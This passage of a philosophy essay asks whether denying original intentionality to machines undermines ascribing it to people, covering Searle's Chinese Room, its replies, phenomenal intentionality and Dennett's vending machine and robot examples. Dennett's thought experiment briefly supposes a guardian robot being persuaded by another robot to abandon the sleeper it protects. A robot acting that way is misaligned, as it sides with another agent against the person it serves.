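# Whether Denying Intentionality to Machines Undermines Attributing It to Humans

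## Original and derived intentionality, and the form of the argument

Intentionality is the property of being about something or representing it. In two examples from the reference-book entry *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland 1987), a belief about icebergs and a film about Paris have this property, but icebergs and Paris do not. Many philosophers hold that human thoughts are about things in their own right, while a computer's states are about things only because people design or interpret them that way. Defenders of the parity argument respond that any reason a philosopher gives for denying intentionality to computers applies just as well to people. If they are right, either people lack intentionality or machines can have it.

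Despite its name, intentionality has little to do with intentions. Intending to catch a train is one of many mental states that have intentionality, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, notes that intentions are no more essential to it than beliefs are. Intentionality and intentions are easy to confuse in the current debate because some arguments about machines do concern intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the words of language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) have no meaning because the models lack the intentions that fix what a speaker's words refer to. A system could in principle lack those intentions and still have inner states that represent things.

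The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern discussion to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. Brentano was puzzled that the object of a thought need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who doesn't. Philosophers therefore distinguish the thing a mental state is about from the state's content, which is how the state represents things to be, and so what would make it true or accurate. The belief that Poseidon is angry has a content even though Poseidon doesn't exist, as does the false belief that Paris is in Belgium.

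### Thoughts, words and thermostats

Words, maps and fuel gauges are a problem for Brentano's claim because they represent things but are not mental. The usual reply is that they get their aboutness from minds.

Suppose someone wonders whether Paris will be crowded. The thought is about Paris without anyone having to read it or agree on a convention. This is original intentionality, which Speaks defines as intentionality that no other intentional phenomenon explains. The word "Paris" is also about the city, but it could have named something else, or nothing. It names the city because people who have thoughts about the city use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

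In *Intentionality*, a short introduction, Ellis gives an example that isolates what the users add. A slab of rock has natural markings that happen to match the layout of a town. It would be a stretch to say that the slab represents the town, since the match is a coincidence. But if someone makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who is about to visit the town, the friend has a map. The pattern is the same as before, and the only difference is that somebody means it as a map.

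In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the best-known defence of these distinctions, Searle treats saying that a thermostat "thinks" it is cold as a harmless figure of speech, like saying that a dry lawn is thirsty. He calls this as-if intentionality and warns that it is not a kind of intentionality at all. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty", by contrast, literally means something, but only because of French speakers.

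A single device can illustrate both derived and as-if intentionality, which causes much confusion. The number on a thermostat's display represents the temperature of the room because people built and calibrated it to do so. That is derived intentionality, and it is real. The thermostat's "thinking" is only as-if. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency and responsibility in language models, distinguishes original from derived intentionality by the kind of error involved. A person who thinks there is a dog where there is none has made a mistake, whereas an instrument with a wrong reading has malfunctioned.

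Searle calls original intentionality "intrinsic", which some readers have taken to mean mysterious or out of reach of science. Searle finds this reading amazing, because a strong desire for a cold beer is intrinsic in his sense and is also an ordinary biological fact. "Original" does not imply either of these things. If a theory used evolution or the thinker's causal history to explain why a thought is about something, the thought would still have original intentionality by Speaks's definition, as long as the explanation did not rely on something else already being about something.

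### The encyclopedia

The intentionality of computers looks derived, and Dennett and Haugeland use an encyclopedia to show why. The printed volumes contain information about thousands of things, but only as a tool that people made for their own use. If someone puts all the data into a computer and turns the index into a question-answering program, people can type questions and get answers instead of looking things up. A naive user might think there was somebody at the other end. But the computer contains the same facts as the books, and those facts got their meaning in the same way and are only quicker to find. If the volumes had no meaning of their own, it is hard to see how faster retrieval could give the computer any.

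One might reply that the program has no goal except to answer, and that a machine with other goals would be different. Dennett and Haugeland go on to consider a chess computer, which has the goal of beating its opponent and might even be said to hide its plans. Some of its states represent the position on the board. Intuitively, though, it is still a toy whose goal was given to it by people and whose states represent things only for us.

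Dennett and Haugeland add that this line of thought is persuasive but "not really an argument", which seems fair, since it moves from one case to the next by resemblance, and the resemblance can fail at some step. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, had already proposed the phrase "original intentionality" for what computers seem to lack, and asked what it takes to have it. A book pays no attention to its own contents, whereas a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and revise them when the evidence went against them. Haugeland found it hard to see what structure or disposition such a robot could still be missing.

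So the intuition needs a reason. The question-answering program and the book must share some feature, which the robot would also have, that explains why none of them means anything by itself. The parity argument can start once someone names that feature.

### The schema

Call the feature R. The argument then runs:

(1) Machines lack original intentionality because they have R.

(2) Whatever has R lacks original intentionality.

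(3) People have R.

(4) So people lack original intentionality.

This argument is valid, meaning that (4) cannot be false if the premises are true. If Rx means "x has R", Ox means "x has original intentionality", and p is any person, then premise (2) is ∀x(Rx → ¬Ox), premise (3) is Rp, and ¬Op follows. The inference from "no fish has lungs" and "this is a fish" to "this has no lungs" has the same form.

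That derivation does not use premise (1). The argument includes it because the opponent asserts it and because it commits the opponent to (2). If something could have both R and original intentionality, R alone would not explain why machines lack original intentionality.

One could object that R may explain the lack of intentionality only together with some further feature S, just as striking a match explains the flame only if the match is not under water. The full reason is then R-and-S, and the parity arguer can run the schema again with R-and-S in place of R. But (3) becomes harder to defend, since people must now have both features. R must also keep the same meaning throughout. If "designed" means "designed by an engineer" in (2) and "shaped by natural selection" in (3), the conclusion does not follow.

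Four candidates for R recur in the literature:

- Being designed by something else. *Artefacts*, an online text on AI and philosophy, states the reasoning in full. Meaning depends on having goals; a machine's goals all trace back to its makers; so its symbols mean something only relative to the makers' purposes. A long line of computers that design other computers would not help, because people stand at the start of it.
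- Working only on the form of symbols. A program moves tokens around according to their type and arrangement, as the rules of chess do with pieces, and what the tokens mean plays no part in the rules. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, gives the premise as "syntax by itself is neither constitutive nor sufficient for semantics". It lies behind Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule without understanding them.
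- Having no single definite content. Haugeland describes a system that prints strings of fifteen arithmetical characters, which people may decode by any one-to-one reassignment of the characters, and there are over a trillion of those. The string =÷3−1−8 comes out as 98 − 6 = 62 on one of Haugeland's decodings and as 12 × 4 = 48 on another. The second makes far better sense, but nothing in the tokens taken by themselves favours it.
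- Being shaped by a simple training goal. A language model gets its abilities from repeated small adjustments that make it better at predicting the next piece of text. On this line of thought its inner states serve prediction, and any appearance that they represent the world is a by-product. Parity arguers look for the human counterpart in natural selection, which favoured whatever left more descendants.

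The parity argument has force only against reasons for doubting machines that plausibly apply to people too. Haugeland discusses a family of objections on which a computer, however well it performs, is a hollow shell because it lacks some X, such as consciousness or caring about anything. One can always treat "lacks X" as a feature R, but if X is consciousness, premise (3) becomes the claim that people are not conscious, which hardly anyone will grant.

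### Four ways to respond

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to avoid (4) must reject a premise or object to the terms it uses.

Some accept (4). Dennett and Haugeland do so at the end of their entry, after an example about a vending machine that is moved to Panama. They conclude that human mental states derive their intentionality just as books and maps do. This is milder than it sounds, because books and maps really are about things. An eliminativist about content goes much further and says that nothing represents anything, brains included. The milder position still raises the question of what human intentionality derives from. If the answer is natural selection, which has no thoughts, then human thoughts have original intentionality by Speaks's definition. Part of the disagreement may therefore be over the word "derived", which can mean "derived from minds" or "derived from something".

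Others deny (3) and say that people do not have R. Searle did so in 1980, in the article that introduced the Chinese Room. He argued that running a program is never enough for intentionality, but that people and animals do more than run programs, because the causal features of their brains produce intentionality. Here R is "having nothing relevant except a program", and people lack R because their biology is also relevant.

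A third group denies (2), so that having R does not rule out original intentionality and some machines may have it. *Artefacts* does this where R is being designed. If chemists synthesised a human being, cell for cell like the rest of us, the result would be an artefact, yet it would presumably have pains, desires and purposes of its own. So being an artefact cannot be what rules out original intentionality. This removes one reason for denying it to machines, but gives no reason to think that any actual computer has it. *Artefacts* also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary computers have more than a thin version, which is that they only take in and put out symbols. That is a different candidate for R, and premise (2) would need a separate defence for it.

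The remaining response is to reject the contrast between original and derived intentionality, so that (4) no longer describes a loss. Ellis calls this view Intentional Egalitarianism. It holds that evolution built people much as people build programs, and that there is only one sort of intentionality for both processes to produce. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defining intentionality as the existence of a finite structure that generates correct and independent outputs over some domain, whether in silicon or in tissue. It counts present language models as having such a structure. This settles the matter only for someone who accepts the definition, and a defender of the contrast will say that it defines something other than intentionality.

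Searle thinks egalitarianism has absurd consequences. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt² to get there, and if no principled line separates such cases from ours, everything in the universe has a mind. But in that passage Searle is defending the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. An egalitarian who drops the distinction between original and derived intentionality can still say that the stone represents nothing, if some other test excludes it. The correct-output definition is one attempt at such a test.

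### Lacking it, and lacking grounds to attribute it

Denying intentionality to machines could "undermine" attributing it to people in two senses. The metaphysical conclusion is (4), that people have no original intentionality. The epistemic conclusion is that we lose our grounds for attributing it to them, though they may still have it.

The two arguments need different premises. Suppose someone tells a user of the automated encyclopedia that its fluent answers are no sign of thought, because the system has R. If R cancels that evidence, it should do so wherever it occurs, so if the user's neighbour also has R, the neighbour's fluent answers are no sign of thought either. This epistemic argument requires only that fluent talk from things with R be a poor guide to whether they have original intentionality, whereas (2) requires R to exclude it. The epistemic argument therefore needs a weaker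 premise about R and supports a weaker conclusion.

Anyone with good reason to believe (4) has good reason to stop attributing original intentionality to people. The converse does not hold, because a person can lose the evidence for something that is true, as when the only witness to an event turns out to be unreliable.

Searle's treatment of other minds shows how the epistemic conclusion can fail even if fluent talk proves nothing. For Searle, behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. It helps us discover mental states in others only because we know how it connects with the causal structure of organisms like ourselves. If physiologists found people whose red and green receptors were swapped, they would have solid evidence that those people saw colours differently, even though they sorted colours just as everyone else does. The neighbour has a brain and sense organs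 as well as fluent speech, so an argument that discounts the speech still leaves the anatomy as evidence. Searle adds that in ordinary life we simply treat other people as conscious, without holding this as a hypothesis. This may weaken the demand for evidence, but it doesn't answer the metaphysical argument, because how we treat people cannot make (4) false if (2) and (3) are true.

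## The view that people have original intentionality and computers do not

The asymmetry view is that people's thoughts have original intentionality and a computer's states do not. Its defenders need a feature R that computers have and people lack, and John Searle looked for one over three decades. He first appealed to the Chinese Room and the causal powers of brains, and later relied increasingly on consciousness.

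### The Chinese Room

The argument began as a reply to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. The programs drew on stored information about, for instance, what usually happens in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) calls this position strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He does not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

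Searle's test is to imagine doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters to one another by shape. Without his knowing, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the characters he passes back answers. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers read like a native speaker's.

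The same people also hand him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. The quality of the answers can't explain that difference, and neither can the program, since he has all of it in the Chinese case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning like this:

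(1) If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.

(2) Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.

(3) So strong AI is false.

A better program would not help, because a person could in principle work through any program by hand. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) extends the point to neural networks, in which many simple units work at once. A machine that takes one step at a time can carry out any computation that a network can, so the man in the room can too.

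Because of the word "thereby", the argument can show only that running a program is not enough to make something understand. A computer might still understand for some other reason, and Searle accepts this. He says that machines can obviously think, because people are machines that think, and he treats it as an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could do so. Defenders of the asymmetry view therefore need a reason, beyond the Chinese Room, to believe that computers have nothing else that would produce understanding.

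### The systems reply

Many critics grant that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this matters. They argue that he is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand. Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

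This inference moves from what a person lacks to what a part of the person lacks, and it isn't generally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's counterexample that modules in our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve such an equation if asked. Searle considers whether a subsystem in the man understands Chinese, and answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that is how the Chinese symbols seem to the English speaker, and the critics were asking whether someone other than the English speaker understands them.

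The philosopher David Cole illustrates this by imagining that the people outside the room ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what the speaker had for breakfast. The answers won't be true of Searle, or express his memories and opinions. A program might also answer questions in Korean, with yet another life story. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is a person distinct from Searle, so his own failure to understand is not evidence about what that person understands. Cole's argument removes Searle's evidence that nobody understands, but it doesn't provide evidence that somebody does.

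Searle thinks the only possible evidence that the whole system understands is its behaviour and its program, and that relying on these begs the question. He adds that his stomach also has inputs and outputs, and that at some level of description it runs any number of programs. If input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand. A defender of the systems reply therefore has to say which kinds of organisation are sufficient for understanding.

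A parity argument also applies here. In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, Dyer imagines scientists discovering that a tiny creature controls all our neurons. It reads the inputs to each one and looks up the right output in a book of instructions, without understanding what it is doing. Dyer doubts that we would conclude that we don't understand English. If that is right, a system can understand something even if whatever operates it does not. Searle could respond that the creature is working real neurons, which may have effects that aren't described in the book. But then his argument would depend on what the system is made of, and the ignorance of the man in the Chinese room would not support it.

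Paul and Patricia Churchland apply the same standard to people and computers in an article excerpted in MIT's *Could a machine think?* (2015). They observe that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. So if the lack of understanding in its parts ruled out original intentionality in a computer, it would rule it out in people too. They are responding to a thought experiment in which a gymnasium full of people act as the units of a neural network. They estimate that a fair simulation of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of ten thousand earths, and they see no guarantee that such a system would fail to think. Searle agrees that a large enough crowd might have mental features that its members lack, but he denies that the computation would be the reason.

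Searle and defenders of the systems reply both accept that a whole can have properties its parts lack. The defenders assume that the right organisation produces understanding, whatever the parts are made of, and Searle assumes that it does not.

### Form and content

The 1990 article replaces the story with premises, which Searle calls axioms:

- Programs are formal.
- Human minds have mental contents.
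- Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
- So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle supports the premise about form and content with the Chinese Room and with a separate argument in MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015). He imagines getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window takes them to be stock market predictions. As with Haugeland's strings of characters, nothing in the symbols favours one reading over the other, and Searle concludes that they have no content of their own.

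The Churchlands object that the premise about form provides 90 percent of the support for the conclusion, and that nobody is entitled to assume it, because AI research had set out to discover whether the right arrangement of symbols could produce thought. They imagine a critic in the 1860s who rejects James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that forces alone can't produce light. The critic is wrong because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, which oscillate about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see. People might have equally bad reasons for thinking that the Chinese Room contains no meaning.

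Searle replies that the analogy fails because electromagnetism has physical effects, while formal symbols such as 0 and 1 are abstractions and have none for further research to discover.

That seems true of 0s and 1s, but a running computer is a physical system. The philosopher David Chalmers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, parodies the argument with a cake. In his version, recipes are purely formal, form does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. A recipe on a shelf isn't crumbly, but when someone carries it out with flour and an oven, its instructions determine what the physical ingredients do. Likewise, a running program organises an enormous number of physical switches. Searle can answer that the flour makes the cake crumbly and that the same recipe carried out in sand would not. His premises are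 therefore about programs, and a conclusion about computers also depends on whether silicon has the physical properties that intentionality requires.

### The brain simulator reply

One of the objections Searle listed in 1980 is explicitly a parity argument. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. According to the objection, if we deny that the machine understands, we must also deny that the Chinese speaker does, because there is no relevant difference between them at the level of the synapses.

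A neuron fires when the electrical and chemical signals that reach it add up in the right way, and what those signals mean makes no difference beyond their physical properties. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that, by Searle's reasoning, brains can't understand anything, because they work by manipulating concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves. If a system can't have original intentionality because each of its steps depends only on physical form, then people don't have it either.

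Searle replies by having the man in the room operate a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The rules tell him which valves to open, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The simulation reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out what he thinks matters about the brain, "its causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states". He can therefore accept everything the objection says about neurons and still hold that a computer lacks intentionality, because its program supplies only form and brains supply more.

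The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pipes example rests on different evidence from the original story, in which Searle could report that he didn't understand. Nobody can report on behalf of the pipes, so he relies on the intuition that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. Leibniz had a similar thought. If we enlarged a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walked in, he argued, we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. The same would be true of an enlarged brain, so the intuition gives us no way to distinguish pipes from brains. Searle distinguishes them because he already knows that brains produce understanding. He is right about brains, but that is no reason to think that pipes couldn't produce it too.

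A thought experiment about gradually replacing neurons raises problems for both Searle and his opponents. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn suggested, the person would keep speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything. Searle has to accept that this could happen with no outward sign, and perhaps without any single replacement making the difference. His opponents have to assume that a neuron's inputs and outputs are all that matters about it, which is close to what the thought experiment was supposed to prove.

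### What "causal powers" explains

Searle infers that because brains cause minds, anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. Similarly, he says, an electric motor needs at least the same power output as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, however the motor works inside.

An engineer can measure an engine's output on a test bench without putting it in a car, but we have no such measure for the power to produce understanding. All we know about this power is that brains have it and that it produces intentionality. As it stands, "the right causal powers" is only a name for what needs explaining, so if we say that people have original intentionality because their brains have these powers, we are saying only that brains produce it because they are able to.

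Searle does give one example of what an explanation would look like. The hormone angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, certain neurons fire there, and the person feels thirsty. This is real physiology, and nobody expects a simulation of it to make a computer thirsty. But it explains only when thirst occurs, not why the resulting state is a desire for water rather than, say, salt, which an account of content has to explain. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden similarly objects that what seems to matter psychologically is the information the biochemistry carries, not the biochemistry itself.

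Searle also remarks that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and in the 1990 article he adds that a simulated stomach won't digest pizza. But simulating some processes does carry them out. Dyer imagines a football field full of people who raise and lower their arms according to rules, so that together they work like the circuits of a pocket calculator. None of them knows what the group is doing, but Dyer says it really adds. Searle would reply that this counts as adding only to whoever interprets the result, and Dretske agreed in 1985 that people do the adding, using machines. The remark about rain therefore doesn't settle anything until we know whether understanding is more like digestion or addition.

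The asymmetry view also requires that computers lack the power that brains have. Searle said in 1980 that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff", but in 1990 he described it as "up for grabs" whether people could build thinking systems out of something other than brain tissue. In the excerpts that MIT reproduces, he also considered whether his computer might give off consciousness as it gives off heat and a humming noise. He thought the idea was scientifically out of the question, but said that the Chinese Room was never supposed to refute it. Recent applications of the asymmetry view have the same gap. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* denies that language models have intrinsic intentionality while remaining neutral on what intrinsic intentionality physically consists in.

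*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes up Nasuto and Bishop's argument that hunger, pain and metabolic needs make an organism's situation matter to the organism itself, and that clever behaviour alone could not do this for a robot. This is a better candidate than an unnamed power, since people have metabolisms and computers don't. But the paper also discusses a "zombie mouse", which avoids predators and looks for food just as a real mouse does and has no experience. It concludes that such a mouse would be a tin-can robot made of biological parts and would understand nothing. If so, living tissue isn't enough for understanding either, and the two mice differ in that only the real one is conscious.

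### Whether anything is a computer in itself

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumes that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture from 1990, he argues that they do so only relative to the people who use them. A computer physically contains voltages, not 0s and 1s. Engineers decide which voltage counts as a 1, and they could have used cogs or running water instead. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, but something is a carburettor because of its physical effect, and no physical effect makes something a 1. Searle concludes that computation is not a feature of the physical world in the way that photosynthesis is. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one, and he thinks the same is true of computers.

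He illustrates this with the wall behind him. So many molecules are moving in it that some pattern among them must match the structure of Wordstar, an early word processor, so on the textbook definition the wall is running Wordstar. Critics including Chalmers and Ned Block reply that a system running a program must also be one that would have responded as the program specifies if its input had been different, and the wall would not have. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) proposes similar conditions. The computational organisation must belong to the system independently of any observer, and must show up in what happens when someone intervenes on the system's causes.

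Searle expected this sort of repair and thought it would probably deal with the wall example. He denies that it solves the deeper problem, because a causal pattern is a computation only if someone treats it as one. The critics can perhaps concede his use of the word "computation". If a machine has a definite causal organisation regardless of who observes it, they can still ask whether that organisation gives its states content.

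The lecture also creates a difficulty for Searle. In 1980 he argued that computers lack intentionality because they only manipulate symbols. But if a machine manipulates symbols only relative to an observer, as he says in the lecture, then symbol manipulation is not a fact about the machine itself and can't explain what the machine lacks. In itself the computer is an electronic circuit and the brain is a biological one. Both run programs under some description, as Searle says everything does. If running a program under some description ruled out original intentionality, people would lack it too. If it doesn't, the question is again which circuits have the right powers.

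The lecture does support the claim that original intentionality exists somewhere. Searle objects to theories on which the visual system computes a description of the scene in front of the eyes, because they leave open who reads the description. If computation always needs an interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts can't consist of computations that need another interpreter, or the explanation never ends. So someone's thoughts must have meaning without an outside interpreter, but the argument doesn't establish whose.

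### Consciousness as the source of content

Searle later ties original intentionality to consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he proposes the Connection Principle, that an unconscious state has intentionality only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. His argument relies on what he calls aspectual shape, the particular way in which we always think of a thing. A person who has never thought of water as H₂O may want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle holds that a mental state's aspectual shape is essential to which state it is, and that we have no notion of intrinsic intentionality apart from access to consciousness.

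Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, find the argument weak. They think potential consciousness is just the only thing Searle can think of that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind. Under Searle's principle, the rules and representations that psychologists postulate aren't mental if nobody could ever become aware of them. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether they are.

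Other philosophers have developed the idea into theories of phenomenal intentionality. "Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or being in pain. Horgan and Tienson, in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002), argue that experience has content just by being the experience it is. When someone seems to see an apple on a table, the experience itself presents the world as being a certain way, and it is accurate if the world is that way. Anyone with exactly the same experience would share that content, even a brain kept alive in a vat. Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), also holds that intentionality originates in conscious experience and that other things get it from there. Mendelovici goes further in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) and identifies original intentionality with phenomenal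 consciousness. Horgan later applied the approach to the Chinese Room. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says its real moral is that original intentionality requires internal states whose phenomenal character is "inherently intentional".

Unlike the appeal to causal powers, these theories identify the extra ingredient, and it is one that each of us knows firsthand. They also face two well-known difficulties.

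One problem for views that ground original intentionality in consciousness is that people believe things while they are not conscious of them. A sleeping doctor still believes that penicillin kills bacteria. Searle would say that she could wake up and think it. Kriegel answers that such a belief has its content because an ideal interpreter would ascribe it to the doctor, and Mendelovici appeals to the doctor's readiness to accept the content as hers. On Kriegel's account, most of what a person believes at any moment has derived intentionality, so the contrast between people and machines becomes one between conscious episodes and everything else. If an interpreter can give content to a sleeping doctor's beliefs, anyone who denies that an interpreter could do the same for a machine needs a further argument.

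The other difficulty is that thoughts that feel the same can be about different things. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical make-up. Before chemistry, someone there might have exactly the same experiences as someone here, yet only the person on Earth would be thinking about water. Horgan and Tienson reply by separating two kinds of content. Experience fixes the content the two thinkers share, which is roughly that of a clear, drinkable liquid found around here, and their surroundings determine which liquid that is. This seems a reasonable reply, but it means conceding that experience alone doesn't make a thought about water. Connections with the world are also needed, and a critic will ask whether those connections could be enough without experience.

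A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against the idea that conscious experience fixes content. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience fixes content, you understood the wrong question and gave the right answer by luck, or by some process that didn't involve your understanding. Many people would rather say that the experience played no role.

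If a phenomenal theory withstands these objections, the parity argument fails, because people are conscious. But the asymmetry view also requires that machines aren't conscious, and a theory of where content comes from doesn't establish that. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the opposing view, that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the relevant functional and representational dynamics of a conscious mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the question as open.

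Anyone who holds that computers lack original intentionality because they lack consciousness needs a reason for denying that they are conscious. The usual reasons are that people designed them, that they work on form alone, or that they are made of the wrong material. A defender of the parity argument can reply to each reason as before, now applying the argument to consciousness instead of original intentionality. Neurons also work on physical form, and a single neuron is no more obviously conscious than it is obviously intelligent. Chalmers uses gradual neuron replacement to argue in this way that experience is unlikely to disappear while the organisation of the system stays the same. Appealing to consciousness therefore moves the dispute to a question that is at least as hard.

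In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness alone wouldn't give a machine meaning. A person can carefully copy Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and is copying on purpose, but the signs have meaning only for Egyptologists. In the same way, a conscious language model's sentences might mean nothing to the model. Krzanowski argues that it would also need to be committed to how things are, with beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself and a capacity to recognise its mistakes.

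The example shows that a conscious being can produce meaningful signs without meaning anything by them, so being conscious doesn't entail understanding what one writes. But it doesn't show that a conscious being could lack original intentionality altogether. The copier still sees the shapes and believes that the pen is running dry, and can be wrong about both. Horgan and Tienson would say that they had this kind of intentionality in mind. Similarly, a conscious machine might have experiences that are about something, though perhaps not about what its sentences mean.

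## Dennett's argument that human intentionality is derived too

Daniel Dennett agrees with Searle and the phenomenal theorists that a computer's intentionality is derived. They look for something in people that makes human intentionality original, but Dennett argues that it is derived too. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, calls this strategy surprising because defenders of thinking machines usually deny that a machine's intentionality is derived. One advantage of the strategy is that using it doesn't require knowing what computers can do.

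Dennett sets out the argument in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), which develops the vending machine example from his entry with Haugeland. The essay grew out of a 1985 conversation in which Dennett offered a coin-testing device as a simple case of error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett had counted as an ally against Searle, answered that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts.

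### The vending machine

Dennett describes a soft-drink machine in the United States that has a device for testing coins. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. The device sometimes makes mistakes. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, and it rejects some good quarters.

A slug of the right size, weight and material puts the device into Q by the same physical laws as a quarter does. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Without them, we could just as well call it a quarter-or-slug detector that is working perfectly.

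Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck those coins from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. A quarter-balboa puts the device into the same physical state that a US quarter does, but in Panama accepting the quarter-balboa is correct, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The meaning of the state has changed without any change inside the device.

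Dennett thinks that when the device's acceptances change meaning depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first quarter-balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones mean "quarter-balboa" only once somebody has noticed that the device is useful and put it to work. Dennett also imagines giving the device a memory of sorts, a counter that still shows ten years of service in the United States, but it's hard to see why the number on a counter should decide what the next acceptance means.

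Few people object to any of this, because it's only a vending machine. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett explains that he chose such a simple device for that reason. Once everyone agrees about it, anyone who believes in original intentionality has to identify what in more complicated cases would bring different principles into play.

Dennett's parallel case is a man called Jones, who sees a horse and thinks it is one. Someone then takes Jones to a planet that has schmorses, which look exactly like horses but belong to a different kind. The inhabitants call them "horses", so what Jones says doesn't help us interpret him. When he sees a schmorse, does he wrongly believe it's a horse, or rightly believe it's a schmorse? Many philosophers feel that he must really be in one state or the other, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones as we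 treated the vending machine.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

People are vastly more sophisticated than coin testers, and one might think that this makes the difference. Dennett's second example is about that.

Suppose you want to experience the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your distant descendants to look after it. You could install it permanently in a good spot, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

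You'll be asleep, so the robot will have to make its own plans, find energy and recognise danger. If other sleepers have the same idea, their robots will compete with yours for fuel, and yours will need to judge when to cooperate with them. It will also have to monitor its own states, which will let it report them and comment on what they mean. Some of its projects may last a century and some may be foolish. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you and sacrifice itself for some other cause.

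Someone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot doesn't really plan or see anything, and that any meaning its states have comes from its job of protecting you. Dennett replies that we are in much the same situation. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for "selfish" genes. Genes don't literally want anything, but the ones that helped to build bodies good at finding food and escaping predators left more copies of themselves. Bodies like ours exist because they preserved genes, just as the robot exists because it preserves you. Our interests can also diverge from those of our genes, as the robot's can from yours.

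Put as a series of steps, the argument is:

(1) The vending machine's state means what it does because of purposes that come from outside the machine, so its intentionality is derived.

(2) The robot also exists to serve purposes that come from outside it. If that is enough to make intentionality derived, the robot's intentionality will remain derived no matter how much it plans, learns or monitors itself.

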